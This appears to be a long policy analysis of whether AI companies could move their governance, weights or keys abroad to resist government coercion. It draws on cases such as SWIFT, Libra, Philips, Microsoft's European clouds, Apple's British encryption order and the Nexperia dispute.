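The Treasury could have argued that SWIFT's American office still controlled those messages, under the same test that covered Microsoft's emails, but it negotiated with the EU instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a second in July, which took effect on 1 August. Under it, the Treasury sends its requests to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. SWIFT must supply the data once Europol has confirmed that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that Europol had approved all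 of the early written requests, although they were too vague to check properly.

SWIFT's move removed the copy of its data in the United States, which gave European institutions a new say over American access. They allowed transfers on conditions, partly because European police also wanted the leads. A host state that shared Washington's fears about an AI model might give the United States the model's weights on similar terms.

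The move did not help SWIFT resist an order to stop a service. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, it warned SWIFT of possible penalties for continuing to serve sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended several of those banks that November despite the EU blocking regulation, saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. Its directors came from large banks that depended on access to the dollar.

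### Libra and RISC-V in Switzerland

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that an association in Geneva would govern. The association had 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber. Facebook planned to have one vote among many, and major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, so on paper no single company or government could control the currency.

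On 8 October two American senators wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that companies that joined Libra could expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business. PayPal had already left, and those three withdrew within days. Only 21 members signed the charter in Geneva on 14 October.

The association scaled back its plans, applied for a Swiss licence and changed its name to Diem. In May 2021 it withdrew the application and moved its main operations to the United States, where it hoped to issue a dollar currency through a Californian bank. It sold its assets to that bank in January 2022. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, who had overseen the SWIFT programme at the US Treasury, said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

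The United States needed only to frighten Libra members that earned much of their money in America, so Switzerland never had to decide whether to defend the project. The United States had even more influence once the project wanted an American bank. An AI company's foundation would be exposed to the same pressure if its trustees were executives of companies with large American businesses.

RISC-V's move to Switzerland went better. RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is a free standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. A foundation in Delaware managed it until March 2020, when a Swiss association took over. The United States had blacklisted the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and some foreign members worried that Washington might cut them off from the standard too. Calista Redmond, the foundation's chief executive, said the government had not restricted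 the foundation, but that members wanted to avoid political disruption.

In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Biden administration to limit American companies' work with China on RISC-V. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but it has apparently imposed no restriction on the standard itself. The RISC-V association's Swiss address may have reassured foreign members, but publishing the standard protects them better, because anyone can download it and American export rules generally don't cover published technology. American chip designers still have to obey those rules wherever the association is based.

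A move that was mostly paperwork was enough for RISC-V's managers because they had no secret to guard and no service to keep running. An AI company could get similar protection by publishing its weights, but then no foreign body could keep those weights from a government.

### Philips in 1940

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, arranged a foreign veto that worked. Fearing a German invasion, its managers put the company's British and American businesses into trusts before the war, with the Hartford National Bank and Trust Company as trustee in the United States. In April 1940 the Dutch parliament passed a law that let companies move their legal seat to the colonies, and Philips moved its seat to Curaçao in the Caribbean.

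Germany invaded on 10 May. Several senior managers escaped through England to the United States, while Frits Philips, the founder's son, stayed in Eindhoven to run the factories. The Germans appointed administrators to supervise him and used the factories for war production. In 1943 they imprisoned him for several months after a strike. But they could not use the Dutch head office to take over the company's businesses in Britain and America, which worked for the Allies.

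The American trust does well on all three questions. Philips's managers in Eindhoven could not simply dismiss the trustee, the factories and patents were in the United States, and they could not run the American business without American help. The trust's independence also lasted long after the danger had passed, and Philips did not regain full control of its American business until 1987. Before then, the American company declined to sell Philips's video recorder and sold Japanese machines in the rival VHS format.

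An AI company would find this hard to copy. Philips was resisting an invader with the help of its own government, which had passed the necessary law, and its host states were at war with the invader. An American AI company resisting Washington would have no such law, and its host states would probably depend on American protection. Philips also saved only what was already abroad. An AI company's main data centres and research staff, the equivalent of the Eindhoven factories, would remain under the government's control.

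### Microsoft's European arrangements

In November 2015, while Microsoft was fighting the warrant for the Dublin emails, it announced a German cloud service with an independent data trustee. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customer data stored in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. Microsoft's engineers could see the data only if the customer or T-Systems allowed it, for a limited time and under T-Systems' supervision.

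This gave much stronger protection than hiring German staff. Microsoft didn't own T-Systems, could not dismiss its managers and had no right to demand the data, so it could have argued in an American court that it did not control the data. No public case tested that argument. Customers paid more for a service that had fewer features and was cut off from the rest of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in August 2018 and closed the service in October 2021. T-Systems' control over access to the data gave it no power to make Microsoft keep supplying the software.

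Microsoft made different promises on 30 April 2025, when many Europeans feared that President Trump might order American companies to cut them off. It said a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its European data centres under European law. It also promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if necessary.

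The European board does poorly on the three questions because Microsoft owns the business that the board oversees, can ordinarily replace its directors, and has engineers in the United States who write the updates. The promise to sue helps only against an unlawful order. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read such pledges from Microsoft and Amazon as an implicit admission that their services remain under American jurisdiction.

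On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, about data that French public bodies kept with the company. Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee Microsoft would never give it to the American authorities without France's agreement, but that this had never happened. He said Microsoft would resist unfounded requests but had to comply with valid ones.

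The promise to keep code in Switzerland may be the most valuable, since the code would remain there even if Microsoft changed its mind. But code is only part of a cloud service, and the partners would also need engineers who had practised running the service. An AI company could similarly leave encrypted weights with an agent in Zurich, who would release the key to a European operator if headquarters had to stop serving Europe. The agent would need to have everything in advance, in case of another export order like the one of June 2026.

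### Operators the parent cannot command

A company can also let an independent firm run the service. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, offer Microsoft's software from data centres they operate themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish such partner-operated clouds from those the American company runs itself with extra technical controls. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its global network, but Amazon still owns it.

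Ownership matters most when headquarters gives an order that local managers don't want to follow. If an American company tells its wholly owned German subsidiary to switch off a model, it can replace managers who refuse. If it gives the same order to Bleu, which it doesn't own, it can only threaten to end the contract and withhold updates. Bleu could keep running the version it had, at least until a serious security flaw appeared or its licence ran out.

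To run an AI model this way, an operator would need its own weights, chips and staff, and a licence that would survive an order from the home state. Headquarters would also have to lose all remote access, because the home state could order headquarters to use any that remained.

Under these terms, the AI company can't withdraw the model if it discovers a dangerous flaw, and it can stop the operator from weakening the safeguards only by suing in the operator's country. It might keep a right to demand a shutdown for safety reasons, but its government could then force it to claim a safety problem. An outside panel could decide whether a shutdown request was genuine, though its members would need to understand the model and act quickly.

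### Bostrom's overseas holding companies

Bostrom suggests that an AI company put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies to make expropriation harder. He recommends learning from oil and mining companies that work in countries with unstable governments or weak courts.

Those companies use holding companies mainly to gain the protection of investment treaties, which let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration. ExxonMobil put a Dutch holding company above its Venezuelan projects in 2005 and 2006, and Venezuela nationalised them in 2007. Arbitrators accepted the new structure for disputes that arose after the change and awarded ExxonMobil about $1.6 billion in 2014, but a later panel annulled most of the award. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes.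 Arbitrators threw out its claim in 2015 because the company had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable.

An American AI company seeking protection under an investment treaty would have to choose its foreign base carefully. The United States has no modern investment treaty with Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands or Britain that would let a company bring a claim against a government. Its trade agreement with Singapore allows such claims, but makes an exception for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. Treaties also often let a government deny protection to a shell company that its own citizens control. Even a successful claim would normally bring money years later, and would not return the model weights.

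That may be enough for Bostrom's purpose, which is to reassure investors, but it does little to prevent misuse. A federal statute already lets the US government use patented or copyrighted work without the owner's permission, leaving the owner to sue for compensation. If a Singaporean company owned the copyright in a model's code while the weights stayed in Oregon, the government could take the weights and dispute the compensation later.

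### How the home state can respond

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can impose conditions, and the President can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. CFIUS rules define control as the power to decide important matters, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or "a special share". A Swiss foundation that could appoint most of an AI company's directors would closely fit that definition. CFIUS can also review an investment that doesn't give a foreigner control, if it gives them a board seat or access to secret technical information at a company with critical technology.

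The company might try to avoid a review by setting up the foundation itself without selling it anything. Foreign companies that are mostly owned by Americans are sometimes exempt from the rules, but a foundation has no owners, so it probably wouldn't qualify. If officials treated the foundation's special share as a foreign acquisition, they could demand American trustees, which would defeat the foundation's purpose.

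A company that wants classified work faces stricter limits. The Pentagon checks it for foreign ownership, control or influence, and can refuse a security clearance until the company has reduced the risk. Bostrom notes that the remedies can include a cap on foreign ownership and restrictions on foreign investors' votes and access to information. A company that does not want defence contracts can ignore these limits, but few leading AI companies are in that position. American law also denies federal contracts to many companies that have moved their legal headquarters abroad but kept mostly the same shareholders.

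The proxy agreement, one of the Pentagon's remedies for foreign ownership, is a good model for dispersal. The foreign owner of an American defence company gives its votes to government-approved US citizens, who run the company independently. The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few matters, such as selling the business, but it can't order these citizens to send secrets abroad.

An AI company could set up an Irish subsidiary in the same way, with Irish citizens holding the votes and Irish law forbidding the parent to interfere. Because the parent could not replace the directors, an American judge would have more trouble finding that it controlled the subsidiary's weights. But the American version works because the Pentagon inspects it and can withdraw the company's contracts. Ireland would need its own inspectors and a strong interest in enforcing the arrangement.

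### Where the governing bodies are in late 2026

None of the leading American AI companies has put its highest governing body abroad.

| Company | Who has ultimate control | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board with a majority chosen by the trust; founders' company with 50.1% of general votes | Delaware company based in San Francisco |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's board | Delaware company based in San Francisco |
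| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where the founders hold a majority of votes | Delaware company based in California; the laboratory's headquarters are in London |
| Mistral | Its founders and investors | Paris |
| Alibaba | A group of partners with power to nominate most directors | Cayman Islands company based in Hangzhou |

Google DeepMind comes closest of these to being a leading American laboratory based abroad, but Alphabet owns it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind couldn't become more independent without its owner's consent, even though its founders, many of its researchers and its head office were in London.

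Alibaba's Cayman Islands registration gives it little independence from China. The company's leadership, staff and most of its customers are in China, and in 2021 the Chinese competition regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion. Companies register in the Cayman Islands to raise foreign money more easily, and the islands' government has neither the means nor much reason to defend Alibaba against Beijing.

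### Britain's approaches to Anthropic

Britain tried to persuade Anthropic to expand there after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. PYMNTS's *UK Courts Anthropic Amid Transatlantic Tensions Over AI Policy* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes proposals for a larger London office and a stock-market listing in both Britain and the United States. The prime minister's office supported them, and officials intended to present them to Amodei when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to him to promote the city. Anthropic already had about 200 staff there, including some 60 researchers, and had hired the former prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser.

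In mid-April, Anthropic announced new London offices with room for about 800 people, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). The government's efforts may have helped, and DIGIT, a British technology news site, saw the announcement as a sign that they were paying off. But it came less than two weeks after the first reports of the proposals, and companies usually take longer than that to find offices that size. The same week, OpenAI announced its first permanent London office, with room for 544 people, which suggests that both companies mainly wanted the city's researchers.

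Britain got no special treatment for hosting Anthropic's larger London office when the US government cut off foreigners' access to the company's two best models in June. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of a British exemption. The London staff work for a company run from San Francisco, and Britain had no seat on its board.

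The dual listing did not happen, and Anthropic applied to list only on Nasdaq, in New York. One person familiar with the talks had called a dual listing aspirational and unlikely. Anthropic still sold shares to the British public through an investment platform called RetailBook (Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*). Under rules Britain introduced in January 2026, it did not need a separate British prospectus. SpaceX had used the same route in June to sell $364 million of shares (杨, 2026, *Anthropic向英国个人投资者配售渠道曝光*). Lawyers now warn that American companies may see little reason to list in London if they can reach British investors this way (Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings*).

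A London listing would have given Britain some power over what Anthropic told investors, but none over its models. Bostrom also discusses overseas listings, mainly as a way to avoid burdensome American disclosure rules. Owning shares gives foreigners a little more influence. Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. But an American court would hear the case, and directors who had obeyed a lawful order would have a strong defence.

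Anthropic's founders hold a special share that prevents outside investors from outvoting them. The company raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). If the British government had bought every share on offer, it would have held about 5% of the company and 3% of the votes.

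## Pressure from several governments at once

Anthropic's London offices give the British government some power over the company, though they did not protect it from the US government. British police could arrest its staff or search its offices, a court could freeze its British bank accounts, and ministers could threaten to shut it out of the British market. A company spread across ten countries gives ten governments similar powers, which each can use for its own purposes.

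Suppose each host government independently has a 5% chance each year of backing a serious demand with an arrest, a seizure or a ban. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with two host countries (1 − 0.95²) and 40% with ten. If a key is divided among countries, a government must obtain several shares to use it, but it can jail an employee without another government's help.

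A government may punish a company over a dispute with the company's home government. Feldstein (2026) describes how China forced the South Korean conglomerate Lotte out of its market after South Korea announced that it would host an American missile-defence system. Lotte had given up a golf course for the site, but the South Korean government had made the decision. A host state angry about American chip controls could treat an American AI company the same way.

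### When one country's demand changes a product everywhere

A company can sometimes limit a concession to the country that demanded it. App stores and cloud services already treat customers differently depending on their country, and an AI company could filter its model's answers in one country without changing the model.

A change made for one government spreads to users elsewhere when the company can't tell its customers apart, as Anthropic found in June when it disabled two models for everyone. It also spreads when separate versions cost too much to maintain, or when the person under pressure sets the rules for all users, as Telegram's founder did after his arrest in France. Some demands cover users worldwide from the start. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain wanted Apple to be able to read encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world.

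An AI company's sites usually all run the same weights. If a host government made the company retrain its model to stop criticising the president, the company would have to give the altered model to everyone or maintain a second one for that country and test it separately at every release. If the government made the company hand over the weights, the company could not limit the effects to that country, because the government could run its copy anywhere or share it.

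### Five public cases

The table sorts five well-known cases by the leverage that governments used and what they wanted.

| Case | Leverage | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Brazil, 2016 | An executive in jail | Hand over WhatsApp messages | A second judge freed him; Facebook could not supply the messages |
| Apple and Google in Russia, 2021 | Threats to jail local staff | Stop offering an app | Both removed it in Russia |
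| X and Starlink in Brazil, 2024 | Frozen accounts and a closed market | Block users, pay fines and name a representative | X complied and Brazil lifted its ban |
| Apple in Britain, from 2025 | Legal power over a company that sells there | Keep the ability to read encrypted backups | Apple withdrew the feature in Britain; the case continues |
| Nexperia, from 2025 | Dutch control of its shares and board; Chinese control of its factory and exports | Control of the company | The Chinese business has in effect split off |

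On 1 March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, at his home in São Paulo. A judge in the state of Sergipe wanted WhatsApp messages for a drug-trafficking investigation and had already fined Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, 1 million reais (about $250,000), according to *Facebook executive released from jail in Brazil* (Haynes, 2016). Jailing Dzodan could not produce the messages. EFF, an American digital rights group, explained that WhatsApp had no record of their contents, and that American law would also have forbidden Facebook to disclose them without an American warrant. An appeals judge freed Dzodan after nearly 24 hours. That May the Sergipe judge ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp for 72 hours, but another judge lifted the block after about a day.

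Apple and Google could not claim to be unable to comply in Russia, because they could remove an app whenever they liked. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Business Insider, Russian agents went to the home of a Google executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Both companies removed it on 17 September 2021, as three days of voting began. Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*, noted that users in other countries could still see it, but the voters it was meant for were in Russia.

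The comparison suggests that a company can outlast an arrest if it can't do what the government wants and a judge is willing to intervene. But Facebook's inability to comply did not keep Dzodan out of jail, because the judge who ordered his arrest either didn't believe the company was unable to comply or didn't care.

In August 2024, the social network X closed its Brazilian office to avoid having people there whom a judge could threaten. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, had threatened to arrest its legal representative in a dispute over accounts he had ordered X to block. Moraes then froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by SpaceX. X and SpaceX were separate companies, but Elon Musk controlled both, and the court treated them as a "de facto economic group" jointly liable for X's fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme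 Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*. Moraes also blocked X, which had about 20 million users in Brazil, and threatened anyone who got around the block with a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

Starlink first told the telecommunications regulator that it would not block X for its customers, but agreed to comply while its accounts were still frozen, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order*. In September the court took 18.35 million reais, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and unfroze the accounts. X obeyed the remaining orders, paid further fines and named a representative, and Moraes lifted the ban in October, according to Fortune (2024). Keeping the companies separate did not protect Starlink, just as it did not protect OVHcloud.

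### Britain's secret order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's cloud backups on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read them even when served with a warrant. In early 2025 Britain's Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the feature for British users that February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases.

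The American government objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have exposed Americans' data. That month the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission warned Apple and a dozen other companies that weakening Americans' encryption to please a foreign government might break American consumer protection law. But in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users, and that the US government was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

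The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says the decision ended almost two years of official refusal to acknowledge the notice. The tribunal has not published the notice's contents or decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

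So far Apple has kept one country's demand from changing its product elsewhere, though British users lost the protection. The American objections probably helped, and they show that a company's home government can be its strongest defender against a foreign one. If a company had moved its keys and governing bodies abroad to escape US government control, the US government might be less willing to help it.

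### Nexperia's two halves

The Chinese company Wingtech has owned the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia since 2019. Before the dispute over control of Nexperia, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to a local manager cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

Three governments then acted within a week. The United States had put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 30 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The same day, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had allegedly been moving its technology and money to another company he owned. According to Loyens & Loeff, a Dutch law firm, the minister's order barred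 Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for a year. On 4 October China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products, and carmakers soon warned of shortages.

At the request of Zhang's fellow directors, a Dutch court separately suspended him and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The minister suspended his order on 19 November after talks with China, which had begun to let shipments resume. But the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stressed that the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order.

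The dispute has moved into the courts of both countries. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect in China and warned that anyone who helped breach the Chinese court's orders could be liable there, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported. A Nexperia manager with interests in both countries may be unable to satisfy both courts.

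The officials running Nexperia accept that its Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the rest, and are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Neither government gained control of the whole company, which is the outcome supporters of dispersal hope for. But each took control of the part it could reach, and Nexperia lost most of its old supply chain. An AI company with its researchers in one country and most of its chips in another could be divided between the two governments in the same way.

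### Companies that refused or left

All five cases became public through a lawsuit, a leak or an arrest. Cases in which a company quietly complied or refused would be missing from the public record, so these five are little help in estimating how often companies give in. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, complains that Western technology companies in China disclose too little about how they make such decisions for outsiders to judge.

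Some refusals have at least partly worked. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft paused their handling of the city government's requests for data (Reason, 2020). Google later disclosed that it had answered three of 43 requests in the second half of that year, and said none of the three concerned national security. The companies had less success with a threat to leave. In mid-2021 an industry group warned that a planned law against publishing people's personal details could expose its members' staff to prosecution, and that members might stop serving the city (PYMNTS, *Facebook, Google, Twitter could quit Hong Kong over proposed data law*, 2021). Hong Kong passed the law that autumn, and the companies stayed.

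Google did carry out an earlier threat in March 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and redirected users to Hong Kong. As a result, it lost most of its share of the Chinese search market. ExpressVPN, which hides its customers' locations by routing their traffic through its own servers, gave up much less to avoid a rule in India. When India required such companies to record customers' names and addresses in 2022, ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers and served the same customers from Singapore and Britain.

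ExpressVPN had only a few servers to replace, and an AI company that rents a small amount of computing in a host state could leave almost as easily. But a company that has built a gigawatt data centre there would lose an asset worth tens of billions of dollars by leaving, which would give the host government leverage over it.

### Allied, rival or neutral hosts

The home state's allies have the best courts and data centres, but they also have the closest ties to the government the company fears. Megaupload, a file-sharing company registered in Hong Kong, had servers in the United States, the Netherlands and Canada, and its founder, Kim Dotcom, lived in New Zealand. On one day in January 2012, American prosecutors coordinated more than 20 searches in the United States and eight other countries, New Zealand police arrested Dotcom at his home, and the site closed.

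In a more recent case, American officials told Dutch ones in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the American restrictions, according to minutes made public through the Dutch court case. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure, and the allegations against Zhang gave the government its own reason to intervene. Still, a company that put its weights in the Netherlands to resist Washington would have to consider that American officials might be discussing it with the Dutch government.

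Rivals of the home state are much less likely to help it, but they may coerce the company for their own ends. In February 2018, to comply with Chinese law, Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a state-owned partner in Guizhou province and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could then demand the data without going through an American court. Chinese law also expressly allows courts in civil cases to stop business people from leaving the country, according to *Legal Strategy for Commercial Hostage-Taking and Business Exit Bans*, so even a commercial dispute could trap a visiting engineer. An American AI company that placed model weights in China would give the US government a strong reason to intervene.

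Small neutral states may have fewer ambitions, but they are also less able to refuse other governments' demands. Switzerland handed over the names of some UBS clients to protect the bank. In 2021 Swiss authorities, acting on a French request, ordered the encrypted email provider Proton to record the IP address of a climate activist in France, and Proton complied. The United Arab Emirates has more money and ambition than most neutral states, but its leading AI company, G42, still cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

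The best argument for all three kinds of host is that a court or a competing regulator can slow an abuse that the company could not resist alone. Proton could not read the activist's emails and never gave up their contents. British judges made the government admit to an order it wanted to keep secret. A New Zealand judge ruled the warrants against Dotcom invalid within months. The country's Supreme Court later upheld them, but he was still in New Zealand when a minister signed his extradition order in August 2024, more than 12 years after the raid. The courts protected Dotcom far better than they protected Megaupload, which never reopened.

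A company that fears its home government would probably do best to choose a host country that is an allied or neutral democracy, with courts that have ruled against their own government on security matters. Two such hosts with different alliances would be better than one, though each additional host adds another government that can make demands. Hosting in a rival of the home country makes sense only for a company whose model weights are already public.

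### Laws that require local staff or storage

Some governments require technology companies to have staff or offices in their country, whether or not the companies would choose to. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a free-expression organisation, calls rules that require local employees "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. By July 2021 Germany had such rules, and Rest of World's *New laws requiring social media platforms to hire local staff* (2021) listed Brazil, Poland, India, Turkey, Vietnam and Pakistan as countries that had adopted or were considering them. In 2021 Russia ordered 13 large technology companies to keep employees in the country, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia*. Since 2023 it has also required foreign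 hosting and cloud storage companies to have local offices and bank accounts (Geist, 2026).

Data storage rules are spreading too, though many restrict transfers abroad without requiring a local copy. The US government's 2026 report on trade barriers counted 34 jurisdictions with laws on cross-border data flows, up from 27 a year earlier. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects to calling these laws trade barriers because they stop companies from escaping privacy rules by moving data to places with weaker ones. Requiring a local representative also has a legitimate purpose, since a court can't easily serve papers on a company with nobody in the country. The danger of such a requirement depends on what else the state does to the representatives.

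### Giving each government less to use

A company can deny all its staff in a risky country access to the model's weights, though it then loses some local engineering talent and customers there wait longer for repairs. Laws that require local staff seldom forbid such a restriction. India's rules for large social media companies require a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted, but the officer doesn't need access to the company's servers. The EU's AI Act makes foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep technical documents for regulators but not the weights. Restricting access protects the model much better than it protects the employees. Dzodan was arrested even though he had no access to WhatsApp messages, and Russia could use the Google executive in Moscow as leverage because Google wanted to keep her safe.

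The company can also refuse to decrypt its weights in a risky country, and instead run the model elsewhere and let customers connect over the internet. This adds little delay, but the service stops if that country's government blocks the connection, and banks and public bodies that must keep their data at home may not buy it. Most storage laws cover users' data, so the company could keep conversation records in the country and the weights outside it, though this would expose the records to the government. Tech Policy Press' *Reversal of US trade policy threatens the free and open internet* points out that local storage makes it harder for companies to resist abusive demands, because the government no longer needs to go through another country's legal process. Encrypting the records may not help where the law, like Britain's, can require a company to remain able to decrypt them.

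Limiting local managers' authority offers similar protection. If only headquarters can change a model's rules or release a customer's data, government agents can't force either by threatening a local manager. But decisions take longer, and the company gets less respect from local officials, who prefer to deal with someone in charge. Some laws also require a representative who can receive court orders and act on them quickly, which sets a minimum for that person's authority. A company can hire an outside law firm for the role, though that shifts the risk of arrest to the lawyers.

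None of these steps keeps sympathy for a jailed colleague from influencing decisions at headquarters. A company could announce that it will never grant a demand while a government is holding one of its staff. If governments believed it, they would have less reason to arrest anyone. But they would probably test the policy first, and few people would take a job in Moscow under it.

A more humane approach is to write rules for withdrawal in advance. A company might decide that if a government threatens an employee or demands the weights, it will get its staff and their families out, erase its local keys and serve the country from abroad or not at all. It would have to act early, because erasing keys after an order arrives may be a crime and a court can confiscate passports. A government can also forbid a company to move its assets, as the Dutch order against Nexperia did. British law can require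 some companies to tell the government before making changes that would reduce its access to data. Even moving American chips from one host state to another may need a licence from the US government.

If a country requires a local office, a company that closes its office there must either break the law or give up the market, so it has to decide beforehand how much revenue it is willing to lose. Google moved most of its Russian staff abroad after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The authorities seized its local bank account and its Russian subsidiary went into bankruptcy, but Google kept offering free search and email from outside the country. An AI company that charges for its models would find it harder to keep serving customers who could no longer pay.
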